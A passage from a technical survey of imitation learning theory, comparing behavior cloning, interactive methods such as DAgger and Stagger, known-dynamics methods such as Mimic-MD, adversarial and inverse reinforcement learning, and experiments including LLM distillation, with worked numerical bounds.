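At 1% of H, the expert's randomness multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee by 100, and at 0.1% by 1,000. Most of that increase disappears when advantages are small. But the figure of 1,200 is too optimistic, because the second term of the variance bound is larger there, and that term is at least the same order as the bound for a deterministic expert.

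## What querying the expert adds

An interactive learner can ask the expert what to do in the states that its own mistakes lead to, which demonstrations may never show. Whether this reduces the number of episodes needed depends mainly on how easily the expert can recover from those mistakes and on whether the same rule applies at every step of the episode.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known interactive method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It works in rounds:

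1. In the first round the expert acts, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded actions, as in behavior cloning.
2. In every later round the learner's current policy acts, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. After the last round, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

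The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds. This helps when a poor policy would otherwise spend whole episodes in states that a better one never reaches.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get past an obstacle from right next to it. Behavior cloning often left Mario stuck in that position, and more demonstrations did not help. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those states, and later policies learned to jump free. In a racing game on a track floating in space, after 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. Policies trained with behavior cloning kept falling off, however many laps they were trained on.

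Each new policy changes the states in the training data, so it is not obvious that repeating the rounds produces a good policy. The proof treats the rounds as an online learning problem, in which a learner chooses each policy before its loss is known. The loss in round i is the error rate of policy i on the states it visits. A no-regret method has an average loss that exceeds that of the best fixed policy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Refitting to all the data so far has this property for suitable loss functions. So if some policy in the class predicts the expert well on all the collected states, the policies from the N rounds have a low average error rate on the states they visit, and at least one of them has an error rate no higher than that average.

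### Recoverability on the road

DAgger is designed to achieve a low error rate ε′ on the learner's own states, so its bound is με′H rather than εH², the bound for an error rate of ε on the expert's states.

A ten-minute drive with one steering decision per second has a horizon of H = 600. Each second in the middle of the lane earns one unit of reward. On an ordinary road, a driver who takes over after one bad steering command might need three seconds to get back to the middle, so μ = 3. If ε and ε′ are both 0.1%, the bound με′H is 1.8 units, while εH² is 360. On a mountain road without a barrier, one bad command in the first second can lose the reward for the whole drive, so μ = 600 and both bounds are 360.

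Ross and colleagues show that μ stays constant as H grows if the expert, after a mistake by the learner, soon returns to the states it would have visited anyway. Only the expert has to be able to recover. In the Mario example, μ is small because the planner jumps free at once, even though the cloned policy stays stuck until time runs out.

The finite-sample guarantee of Ross and colleagues uses on the order of μ²H² log(1/δ) episodes to bring the gap down to με̂H plus a constant, where ε̂ is the training error of the best policy in hindsight. The number of episodes is therefore quadratic in H, even though the bound on the gap is linear in H for a given error rate. They expected a sharper analysis to reduce the number of episodes.

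### With finitely many states, queries can save a factor of H

Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) showed that, in a finite state space with a deterministic expert, an interactive learner can reduce the error rate on its own states to order S/N, which makes the expected gap at most of order μSH/N. Their learner uses mirror descent, but a simple counting argument gives the same rate.

Suppose the learner repeats the expert's past answers and guesses everywhere else. It can then make a mistake only in a state that it has never seen before at that step. There are SH combinations of state and step, and each can be new only once, so the learner makes at most SH mistakes in all N training episodes together. It commits to each policy before running it, so the mistakes in that episode are an unbiased estimate of how many the policy makes on average. If the learner finally picks one of its N policies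 at random, it therefore makes at most SH/N mistakes per episode on average. Each costs at most μ, and

expected gap ≤ μSH/N.

For 22 states, 50 steps, 1,000 episodes and μ = 1, that is 1.1 units.

Offline learners can't match this. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with at least three states and at least as many actions as steps, any offline learner's worst-case expected gap is at least of order SH²/N (or H, if that is smaller), even when μ = 1. Their proof takes the earlier environment, in which a wrong press trips a breaker for good, and adds an action that gets the expert out of the bad state.

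On the machine, this is a reset button. After the breaker trips, one of the buttons restarts the machine and earns the usual unit for that minute. Suppose this button, like the correct button for each code, varies from minute to minute without a pattern. An expert who takes over after a wrong press loses only one unit, so μ = 1. But the expert never trips the breaker, so no demonstration shows how to reset it.

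An interactive learner can spend one training episode on the tripped machine, asking for the reset button every minute and then pressing something else. In the other 999 episodes it can simply obey the expert. The table gives the smallest possible average gap of an offline learner and the average gap of this interactive learner, for 22 states, 1,000 episodes and as many buttons as minutes:

| | H = 50 | H = 100 |
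|---|---|---|
| No reset button, offline learner | 8.2 | 29.3 |
| Reset button, offline learner | 6.2 | 22.4 |
| Reset button, this interactive learner | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Both learners still encounter codes they have never seen, and they press the wrong button on them equally often. The interactive learner then loses one minute, whereas the offline learner keeps guessing which button resets the machine, with a 1 in 50 or 1 in 100 chance each time. With only two buttons, the offline learner would soon reset the machine by accident, which is why the theorem needs many actions.

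Without a reset button, μ = H and nothing can undo a mistake, which is why queries did not help in the 2020 lower bound. For intermediate values of μ, Rajaraman and colleagues multiply all rewards in the irreversible environment by μ/H. This reduces the largest possible loss from one mistake from H to μ, and the lower bound for interactive learners from order SH²/N to order μSH/N (when N is at least SH). Queries can therefore improve the worst-case guarantee by at most a factor of about H/μ.

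### One rule for the whole episode

The machine with the reset button has a separate rule for every minute. Foster and colleagues argue that this is what makes room for the improvement, and they analyze a version of DAgger with the log loss to show how. At each step, this version weights every candidate rule by the product of the probabilities that the rule gave to the expert's earlier answers at that step. It then acts according to the weighted average. For a deterministic expert in the policy class, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants,

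gap ≤ μ × Σₕ log(|Πₕ|H/δ)/N,

where Πₕ is the set of rules that the policies in Π use at step h.

If the learner picks the rule for each step separately, the values of log|Πₕ| add up to log|Π|. The bound is then of order μ log|Π|/N up to the confidence term, compared with R log|Π|/N for behavior cloning. If one rule covers all steps, every Πₕ is as large as Π, so the sum is H log|Π| and the bound becomes μH log|Π|/N. Under dense rewards, behavior cloning already guarantees H log|Π|/N, so DAgger's guarantee is better only if μ is well below 1.

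For the earlier example with 20 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and dense rewards, 10,000 episodes give the following bounds when μ = 1, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ:

| | Behavior cloning | Log-loss DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One shared rule | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Separate rule for each step | 27.7 | 0.28 |

With μ = 5, both of DAgger's figures rise to 1.4, and for the shared rule its guarantee is worse than behavior cloning's. But querying the expert need not worsen the guarantee, since Li and Zhang prove that a variant of DAgger with fully labeled trajectories matches behavior cloning's guarantee without any assumption about recoverability.

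The H/N lower bound also applies to learners that query the expert, even at μ = 1, so a better analysis of DAgger would not yield a better rate in general. Foster and colleagues conclude that no interactive method improves on log-loss behavior cloning for every policy class that contains the expert.

DAgger won easily in Mario and the racing game with one rule for all steps, but the learners in those experiments probably could not represent their experts. The Mario planner had full access to the game's internal state, while the learner combined screen features linearly. The kart's controller was also linear, and its expert was a human. Foster and colleagues add that early comparisons of DAgger with behavior cloning used other losses, such as hinge or square loss, and did not test how much the choice of loss mattered. The experiments show that interaction can help a great deal, but they don't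 contradict a theorem about learners whose policy class contains the expert.

### Problems where interaction wins anyway

Foster and colleagues construct three problems, each with its own policy class, in which interaction helps for reasons largely unrelated to the horizon.

**A complex first step.** An episode has two steps. The operator first chooses one of 1,000 keys to start a machine, then presses one of two buttons. Half of the keys start the machine in good mode, where either button earns one unit of reward. The others start it in bad mode, where only one button earns the reward. The expert picks at random among the 500 good keys, and also knows the right button in bad mode.

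The demonstrations never show bad mode, so an offline learner has to learn which keys are good. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner is proper, meaning that it must choose a policy from the class. Here, every policy in the class picks at random among some set of 500 keys. Even the best proper learner needs about 550 demonstrations to reduce its expected gap to 1/8 of a unit.

An interactive learner doesn't need to learn which key to pick at the first step. It picks keys at random, ends up in bad mode about half the time, and queries the expert there for the correct button. After ten episodes, it has learned the correct button with probability 99.9%. From then on, it earns the full unit of reward whichever key it picks.

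The restriction to proper learners matters a lot, because an offline learner free to choose any policy could match the expert's reward exactly by always repeating the key from a single demonstration. Foster and colleagues expect a more complicated construction to defeat such learners too, but they don't give one.

**Value feedback.** In some interactive methods, such as AggreVaTe (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), the expert reports how much reward each action would lead to if the expert then took over. Earlier theory showed only that these methods do no worse than DAgger. Foster and colleagues prove that these methods can do far better when the expert's random choices are hard to imitate but the values are easy to use.

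Suppose we change the last example so that bad mode has 1,000 buttons, 500 of which earn the unit, and the expert presses one of those 500 at random. A single report of values identifies all 500 good buttons. An ordinary answer identifies only one, so a proper learner relying on ordinary answers still needs a number of them proportional to the number of buttons.

Adding values to offline demonstrations does not help in this example. The expert earns one unit after every key, good or bad, so all 1,000 keys have the same value at the first step. All buttons have the same value in good mode too, and the demonstrations never reach bad mode, where the values would be useful.

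**Deliberate exploration.** In the earlier example of a machine with a rare fault mode, the learner has to find out whether the green or the red button earns the reward in that mode. Suppose the machine also has a test switch. The expert never uses it, but if someone else turned it on, the expert would press the button that earns the reward in fault mode.

Offline data contain no shift with the switch on. DAgger never turns the switch on either, because it runs only policies built from the class, and neither candidate policy touches the switch. Offline learning and DAgger both still have a worst-case gap of order H/N. A learner that turns the switch on and queries the expert once can identify the expert's whole policy, which reduces its gap to zero.

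The guarantee for this learner holds even if μ = H, because the gap measures only the final policy, not the losses during training. On a real road, those losses may matter if the learner deliberately steers into unfamiliar situations. Foster and colleagues call this problem and the one with the complex first step somewhat contrived. Both show that whether queries help depends on more than recoverability and the horizon.

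### Paying per episode or per answer

All these comparisons count episodes. Li and Zhang instead count labeled states, weighting each interactive answer C times as heavily as one step of a demonstration. By that measure, queries can help even with shared rules.

Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy for an episode, picks one of the visited states at random, asks the expert about that state only, and updates the policy. With M answers, a deterministic expert in the class and probability at least 1 − δ, it guarantees

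gap ≤ μH(log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/M.

The budget for M answers would give behavior cloning CM/H demonstrations, which guarantee a gap of order RH log|Π|/(CM). Stagger's guarantee is therefore better when C is well below R/μ.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 deterministic candidate policies and dense rewards, with H = 1,000, μ = 5 and δ = 5%. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 units, or 1% of H, Stagger needs about 6,450 answers from the expert, while behavior cloning needs about 990 demonstrations, or 990,000 labeled steps. By these bounds, querying the expert takes less effort unless one answer takes more effort than recording about 150 steps.

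Querying the expert reduces the number of labels needed because the learner can skip redundant ones. On the machine with a rare fault mode, one question per shift is enough, whereas behavior cloning uses labels for all H presses. Labeling whole trajectories interactively would also collect redundant labels, and Li and Zhang argue that it requires an extra factor of H labels because the policy can't adapt until the episode is over.

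But Stagger runs a new episode for every answer, so in the example it needs 6,450 episodes instead of 990. Li and Zhang ignore the number of episodes, which is reasonable in a simulator but much less so for a robot that breaks when it falls. The result is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues when measured in episodes.

The value of C depends on the task. An expert may need time to understand a situation that someone else has created, which makes isolated questions slow to answer. Taking control for a few seconds can require less time per state than answering a separate question about each one. Li and Zhang's model does not include this case.

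Experiments compared Stagger with behavior cloning on four simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 steps per episode. When a label from querying the expert counted the same as a label from a demonstration, Stagger was generally more efficient and more stable, and on several tasks it matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. The theorem does not strictly cover these tasks because their actions are continuous.

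### Starting from demonstrations

In practice, a learner often has some demonstrations before it can query the expert. Li and Zhang's hybrid method, Warm-Stagger, first discards every policy that disagrees with the demonstrations and then runs Stagger on the rest. They bound its gap by the smaller of two guarantees, one for the demonstrations and one for the queries. When the policies share a rule, the guarantee for the demonstrations can be up to a factor of H weaker than behavior cloning's, though Li and Zhang conjecture that this loss is avoidable.

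Combining the two sources can also work much better than using either alone. In one example, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal. Sometimes it drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong step takes it to a rest area. The expert never goes to the rest area but knows the way back from it.

- Behavior cloning learns the edge quickly. It rarely sees each part of the slope, so it makes mistakes there, ends up in the rest area and stays until the episode ends.
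- Stagger starts with no idea how to walk along the edge. Its early policies fall off almost immediately, so it learns about the edge very slowly.
- Warm-Stagger learns the edge from demonstrations, slips on the slope, reaches the rest area and asks for the way out. After that, mistakes on the slope hardly matter.

With S states, the hybrid learner matches the expert at a total cost of order S + C, ignoring logarithms. Behavior cloning can still trail the expert by order H at a cost of order HS, and so can Stagger at a cost of order HSC. For S = 1,200, H = 100 and C = 10, ignoring constants, those costs are about 1,200 for the hybrid learner, 120,000 for behavior cloning and 1.2 million for Stagger.

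Li and Zhang also simulated a version with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope. Behavior cloning still performed poorly after its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. The hybrid learner did much better when it started with 800 demonstrated steps, but with only 200 demonstrated steps, it first had to learn more of the edge by falling off it.

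## What knowing or simulating the environment adds

A learner can also recover from a mistake without asking anyone if it knows how the environment responds to each action. In the reset-button example, no demonstration shows which button restarts the machine, but the learner can identify it from the transition probabilities.

According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), an offline learner in the environment behind the quadratic lower bound has an expected loss of order St/N at step t because it never recovers from an earlier mistake. The improvement can come from undoing some of those mistakes, which lowers the loss.

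A learner cannot tell from the dynamics alone which states to aim for, because the rewards are still hidden. It has to estimate from the demonstrations which states the expert would be in at each time step.

### Mimic-MD

In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for deterministic experts and finitely many states. They call it Mimic-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance. It has four steps:

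1. Split the N demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert's action wherever the first half shows it. An episode goes "off the map" when it first reaches a state that the first half misses at that step.
3. In the second half, count how often the expert is off the map in each state at each step, and which action it takes there.
4. Use the known dynamics to compute the same frequencies for the candidate policies, and pick the policy with the smallest total difference from the counts.

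For example, if the expert was off the map and in state 7 at minute 30 in 3 of 500 recordings, the learner tries to be there with probability 0.006.

Behavior cloning has no basis for the choice in step 4, because all policies that copy the recorded actions fit the demonstrations equally well. Mimic-MD uses the dynamics to choose among these policies.

Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2021 that the search in step 4 becomes a linear program if the unknowns are the frequencies of state-action pairs. It looks hard when the unknowns are action probabilities, because the probability of a trajectory is a product of up to H of them. With 22 states, two actions and 50 steps, the linear program has 2,200 unknowns, which is a small problem for standard software.

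### Where H^(3/2) comes from

Until an episode goes off the map, the learner and the expert act identically. They therefore earn the same reward up to that point and go off the map equally often. The rest of the proof bounds what the learner loses afterwards:

1. **Going off the map is rare.** The first half contains N/2 demonstrations, so the expected missing mass at any step is at most 2S/(eN). The expert has gone off the map by step t with probability at most 2St/(eN) on average.
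2. **Rare events have small counting errors.** With N/2 recordings, the typical error in the frequency of an event with probability p is at most √(2p/N). Over S states whose probabilities add up to P, these errors add up to at most √(2SP/N). Putting in P = 2St/(eN) gives about 1.2S√t/N.
3. **The learner is nearly as close to the expert as the counts are.** The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy matches the counts at least as well as the expert's does. Its frequencies therefore differ from the expert's by at most twice the counting error. Only half of that difference can cost reward, because the other half consists of states that the learner visits too often.

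Adding 1.2S√t/N over all steps gives an expected gap of at most about 0.8SH^(3/2)/N. (Rajaraman and colleagues have a larger constant.) The improvement on behavior cloning comes from replacing t with √t at each step. For 22 states and 10,000 demonstrations, the bounds on the expected gap are:

| H | Behavior cloning | Mimic-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 800 | 259 | 40 |

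Each time the horizon quadruples, the bound for behavior cloning grows by a factor of 16 and the bound for Mimic-MD by a factor of 8.

With few demonstrations, trajectories that reach states missing from the demonstrations are no longer rare. Setting P = 1 in the second step gives another bound, H√(2S/N), which is linear in H but shrinks more slowly with N. For 800 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, this bound is 168 units, while the H^(3/2) bound is 403. Mimic-MD satisfies both bounds, so its published rate is the smaller of SH^(3/2)/N and H√(S/N). A version of the guarantee that holds with high probability also has the H^(3/2) rate, with extra logarithmic factors.

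The analysis allows for some error in the dynamics. If the chosen policy misses the best possible match by ε in total, the bound grows by ε. But the analysis requires a deterministic expert. For experts that randomize, the best guarantee that Rajaraman and colleagues list for known dynamics is the one for Mimic-Emp, which doesn't use the dynamics.

### Why three states already force H^(3/2)

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the extra factor of √H comes from the problem itself, not the algorithm. Their main example has four states and works like a machine that starts a shift idle. In each minute that the machine is idle, there is a 1/N chance that the operator must choose a setting, green or red, which the machine then keeps for the rest of the shift. One setting gives a reward of one unit per minute, and the other gives nothing. The expert's choice depends on the minute and follows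 no pattern.

The learner knows all the probabilities but not which setting gives the reward, so it has to be on green as often as the expert. The demonstrations don't show the expert's choice for about 37% of the minutes. Each missing choice changes the share of shifts on green by about 1/N, in a direction that the learner can only guess. Some of these errors cancel, so after t minutes the share is typically off by about 0.3√t/N. Over the whole shift, the reward is typically off by about 0.17H^(3/2)/N, or 0.17 units for 1,000 demonstrations and 100 minutes.

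A version of the example needs only three states. By the theorem, when N is at least 7 and at least 6H, for every learner there is a three-state environment in which the gap is at least of order H^(3/2)/N, with at least some fixed probability. With two states, Mimic-MD's expected gap is at most of order H log H/N.

Unlike the upper bound, the lower bound does not grow with S. An older lower bound for known dynamics, of order SH/N, comes from environments whose state never changes during an episode, so there is nothing to plan. The larger of the two lower bounds is still below SH^(3/2)/N by a factor of S or √H, whichever is smaller. For 22 states and 100 steps, that factor is 10.

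A second mismatch is that the H^(3/2) lower bound concerns the gap on individual datasets, and the average gap can be smaller. The best known lower bound on the average gap is still SH/N, and whether any learner can reach it is an open question.

### Imitation as value estimation

The machine-with-settings example is hard because no one can calculate exactly how much reward the expert earns from the demonstrations alone. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, when the dynamics are known, imitating an expert is closely tied to estimating the expert's value for a given reward function.

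**A good imitator's value is a good estimate of the expert's.** Suppose the learner's gap is at most ε for a reward function r, and also when the reward at every step is 1 − r instead. A policy's value under 1 − r is H minus its value under r, so the second bound means that the learner's value under r exceeds the expert's by at most ε. The learner's value, which it can compute, therefore estimates the expert's with an error of at most ε. If each guarantee fails with probability δ, the estimate fails with probability at most 2δ.

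**A good estimate gives a good imitator.** The estimate of the expert's value has to be within ε of the true value for all reward functions at once. The learner then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall from the estimate, over all reward functions, is smallest. The expert's policy falls short by at most ε, so the chosen policy does too, and its true value is at most 2ε below the expert's under any of the reward functions.

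Mimic-MD is an imitator of this second kind, with an estimate that combines copied actions, known dynamics and counts.

### When the expert is optimal

No policy can beat an expert who is optimal for the true reward, so the gap is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a small average gap then implies a small gap on most datasets. It is therefore enough to match the expert's frequencies on average over datasets, where errors in opposite directions cancel.

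On the machine with settings, a learner can do this by pooling the recorded choices. If 40 of 100 were green, it chooses green with probability 0.4 whenever it must choose, even at minutes for which it has seen the expert's choice. On average over datasets, its probability of ending the shift on green is within order 1/N of the expert's. Rajaraman and colleagues extend this method and guarantee a gap of order H log(NH)/N with 99% probability, for any reward function under which the expert is optimal.

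Their algorithm Mimic-Mixture extends the idea to any environment with known dynamics, for one target state at one step. Among the policies that copy the expert's known actions, it finds the one that reaches the target most often and the one that reaches it least often. Before each episode, it picks one of the two at random, with probabilities set to match how often the expert reaches the target. If the two policies reach it 30% and 10% of the time and the expert reaches it 25% of the time, the algorithm picks the first policy with probability 0.75.

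The learner has to estimate the expert's 25%, and an estimate of 32% would require a probability above 1. Capping the probability at 1 would introduce a bias of order √H/N. Mimic-Mixture instead estimates all three percentages from the same demonstrations, even the two it could compute exactly, so that the resulting probability always lies between 0 and 1. On average, its chance of reaching the target is within order 1/N of the expert's, however long the episode.

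With three states, an optimal expert and a reward only at the last step, this gives a gap of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, with 99% probability. If the expert may be suboptimal, no algorithm can guarantee better than order √H/N with high probability. When the dynamics are unknown, however, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst-case rate.

Mimic-Mixture needs a different policy for each target state. If a single policy matched every state this well on average, its expected gap would be of order SH/N, which would settle the open question about the average.

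### Adversarial imitation and replay estimation

Many practical methods that use a simulator match the expert's frequencies without first copying its actions. The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) (Ho and Ermon, 2016). It trains a reward function to score the expert's recorded behavior above the learner's, while training the learner's policy to score higher under that reward function. Rajaraman and colleagues describe GAIL as the imitator built from value estimates, with the raw recorded frequencies as the estimate.

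Using raw frequencies gives a gap of order H√(S/N). Ignoring constants, this is smaller than behavior cloning's SH²/N when N is below SH², which is 55,000 demonstrations for 22 states and 50 steps. Adversarial methods can therefore have the better guarantee when demonstrations are scarce, and behavior cloning when they are plentiful.

Matching raw frequencies can make a learner do worse, as a small example shows. At the start of a 100-minute shift, the operator presses a green or red button, which puts the machine in mode A or mode B for the whole shift. Green leads to mode A with probability 70%, and red with probability 30%. The expert always presses green, but in ten recorded shifts the machine went into mode A only five times. A learner that minimizes the total difference from the recorded frequencies presses red half the time, because this makes mode A occur in 50% of its shifts. If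 mode A gives one unit per minute, the learner loses about 20 units per shift, even though every recording shows the expert pressing green.

Replay estimation reduces this kind of noise (*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, Swamy et al., 2022). The learner repeatedly replays the expert's known actions in the simulator and uses the resulting frequencies as its target. In the example, pressing green many times shows that mode A should occur in 70% of shifts. For finite state spaces and linear policies, the method achieves Mimic-MD's dependence on H and N, which is the smaller of H^(3/2)/N and H/√N.

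### Learning the dynamics along the way

If there is no simulator, the learner can explore the real environment without seeing rewards. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* analyzes an algorithm called MB-AIL. In each round, MB-AIL runs its current policy for an episode, updates the reward function to favor the expert over its past policies, and keeps every model of the dynamics that fits the observed transitions almost as well as the best one. It then picks the policy and remaining model that together give the highest predicted reward, which leads it to explore where the remaining models' predictions differ.

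With the total reward between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations needed for a gap of ε is of order

σ² log|R|/ε² + log|R|/ε,

up to logarithms, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and σ² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any of them. H does not appear explicitly. This σ² includes randomness from the environment, whereas the variance in the guarantee for behavior cloning counts only the expert's own choices.

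Behavior cloning pays for the number of candidate policies instead, but for a deterministic expert its requirement grows only as 1/ε. In the earlier example with 100 separate rules, log|Π| is 2,773. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions and σ² = 1/4, the largest possible value. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of demonstrations are:

| Gap as a share of the maximum reward | Behavior cloning | MB-AIL |
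|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 million | 1.7 million |
| 0.01% | 28 million | 173 million |

MB-AIL also needs on the order of 1/ε² practice episodes. The paper's lower bound on the number of practice episodes contains a factor exp(−N), which is below 1 in 20,000 for N = 10 demonstrations. The result that MB-AIL needs nearly the fewest practice episodes possible therefore applies only when demonstrations are very scarce.

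In simulated control tasks, a practical version of MB-AIL scored 5,816 on a humanoid robot, close to the expert's 5,885. GAIL scored 1,614 and behavior cloning 343. On two easier robots the differences were smaller, and another adversarial method slightly outperformed MB-AIL on one of those robots.

### Recovering a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behavior, then uses the dynamics to derive a policy from it. Modern versions add a bonus for the policy's entropy (its randomness), with weight β. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), so it favors better actions without always taking the best one.

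Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that learn a reward function as a weighted sum of d known features. Earlier error bounds for such methods shrank like 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations. They prove that if some reward function in the class reproduces the expert's behavior, the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions shrinks like 1/N. If the environment is also deterministic, the divergence is close to d/(2N) on average for large N.

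The fast rate does not carry over directly to the performance gap, because the general bound on the gap is R times the square root of half the divergence. With 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations, the divergence is about 0.005, so the gap is at most 5% of R. Reducing this bound to 0.5% takes 100 times as many demonstrations, as with other guarantees for experts that randomize. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the gap directly when the true reward belongs to the learner's class.

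They show that in a deterministic environment, the method selects the same policy as maximum likelihood over all policies that the candidate reward functions generate. In that setting, inverse reinforcement learning is behavior cloning with a policy class defined by rewards. It needs fewer demonstrations if a few reward features explain the expert but a direct description of the policy would be complicated. Behavior cloning has the advantage when the policy is simple.

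The two methods differ in a random environment. Maximum likelihood should need fewer demonstrations, but it leads to a nonconvex optimization problem. No one knows whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in this setting, even for small finite environments.

### Demonstrations without actions

A video of someone driving shows where the car went but not how the driver moved the wheel and pedals. Behavior cloning can't use such data because it contains no actions to copy. A learner that can practice in the environment can still try to produce the same states.

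This takes more data even if the expert is deterministic. Suppose a green button puts a machine in mode A with probability 51% and a red button does so with probability 49%, and the expert always presses the same button. One recorded press identifies the button. A learner that sees only the resulting modes needs about 6,800 recordings to identify it with 95% confidence. If the expert's button was the better one, a wrong choice lowers the expected reward by 2% of the maximum. Halving the difference between the buttons quadruples the number of recordings needed, so the number grows as 1/ε².

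*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) proves a matching upper bound on this growth for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The learner sees only the reward features of the expert's situations, and these features may depend on the state alone. One part of the algorithm adjusts the weights of the reward function to favor the expert, and another explores the environment and improves the policy for the current weights.

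Their model uses discounted rewards, so H here is the effective horizon. Up to logarithms and the scale of the reward weights, a gap of ε requires H²/ε² expert samples. Each sample is one situation drawn from those the expert visits, not a whole trajectory. The total reward can be as large as H, so a gap of 1% of the maximum requires on the order of 10,000 samples whatever the horizon.

The guarantee requires much more practice, with a number of episodes of order d³H^(9/2) log A/ε², where d is the number of features and A the number of actions. Moulin and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited expert data, some environments require at least order dH²/ε² interactions. For 10 features, H = 100 and a gap of ε = 1, these expressions come to about a trillion episodes and 100,000 interactions. The guarantee's dependence on ε is optimal, but its dependence on the horizon and the number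 of features may be far from optimal.

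## Experiments that vary the number and length of demonstrations

When the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, behavior cloning's guarantee doesn't get worse with longer episodes, provided the total reward stays in the same range. Foster and colleagues tested this in 2024 on four tasks. For each task, they recorded N episodes of H steps from an expert network and trained a second network on the recordings. The second network started from new random weights but had the same architecture, so that it could represent the expert. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most 1 at every H.

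- **Walker2d** is a simulated stick figure that earns reward for walking to the right. The policy reads 17 measurements and controls 6 joints.
- **BeamRider** is an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. The policy sees the screen.
- **Car** is a grid on which a car moves forward one row per step and has to change lanes to avoid obstacles. A collision ends all hope of reward, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.
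- **Dyck** is a text task in which a small transformer has to close every open bracket in the right order, using exactly H symbols. A valid string gives a reward of 1.

For Walker2d and BeamRider, H ranged from 50 to 500. The rescaled gap hardly changed with H on Walker2d and shrank a little on BeamRider. A constant rescaled gap means that the loss in the original reward units grows roughly in proportion to H. If the loss had grown with H², the rescaled gap would have been about ten times as large at 500 steps as at 50. Foster and colleagues suspect that BeamRider improved because longer episodes contain more state-action pairs, which may help in a particular game but aren't guaranteed to help in the worst case.

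The gap grew clearly with H on Dyck and slightly on Car. The first two tasks used the same expert at every H, whereas Dyck and Car needed a new expert for each length. To check whether these new experts became more complicated as H grew, Foster and colleagues computed the logarithm of the product of the norms of each expert's weight matrices. This measure rose with H on both tasks, and much more on Dyck.

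That explanation is plausible but goes beyond the theorem. The transformer's architecture was the same at every length, so the policy class, measured by the number of possible weight settings, was no larger for long strings than for short ones. The norms are a finer measure of complexity, but two tasks are limited evidence that they account for the gap. A stricter test would vary the expert's complexity while holding H fixed.

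Squared error did about as well as log loss on Walker2d and Car, but log loss was more useful for monitoring training. During one Walker2d run with H = N = 500, the log loss on held-out demonstrations closely tracked the policy's reward. When training used squared error instead, policies with nearly the same held-out error could earn quite different rewards.

### Language models and two kinds of expert

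In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with larger networks. They created an expert by improving a base model with reinforcement learning, then trained another copy of the base model to imitate it. They compared two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the expert's answers, which is behavior cloning with the log loss. The second was on-policy distillation, an interactive method in which the learner generates its own answers and the expert supplies the probability it would have given them.

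They also fine-tuned learners on answers from an outside source for two of the three tasks:

| Task | Base model | Outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Correct solutions |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.2-3B, after fine-tuning on reasoning examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

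On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the expert from the same family matched that expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation gave no further gain and was no faster. Fine-tuning on the outside expert fell well short of that accuracy on both tasks, even though DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answers more than 95% of GSM8K questions correctly. It also did more damage to other abilities. After GSM8K training, the learner's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by more than 2 points with the outside expert but by at most 0.5 points with the same-family expert.

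Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the learner can represent the expert, but it could also come from how far the expert is from the learner's initial model. Reinforcement learning started from the learner's initial weights and included a small penalty for moving away from the initial model, so the resulting expert was probably close to where the learner began. An outside expert is further away, and learning to imitate it could take more demonstrations even if the learner could represent it. Varying N for both kinds of expert until the curves leveled off would help separate these explanations.

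Another experiment in the same paper shows how loose a bound based on the distance between policies can be. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it answered competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The difference in answer length alone implies a total variation distance of at least 30% between the two models. A bound of R times this distance therefore allows an accuracy gap of at least 30 percentage points, but the measured gap was 5.5 points.

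The choice of expert also matters for interactive learning. On the same AIME problems, distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised a 1.5-billion-parameter learner's accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, but distillation from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also a 7-billion-parameter model, raised it only to 27.1%.

### Training on only part of each demonstration

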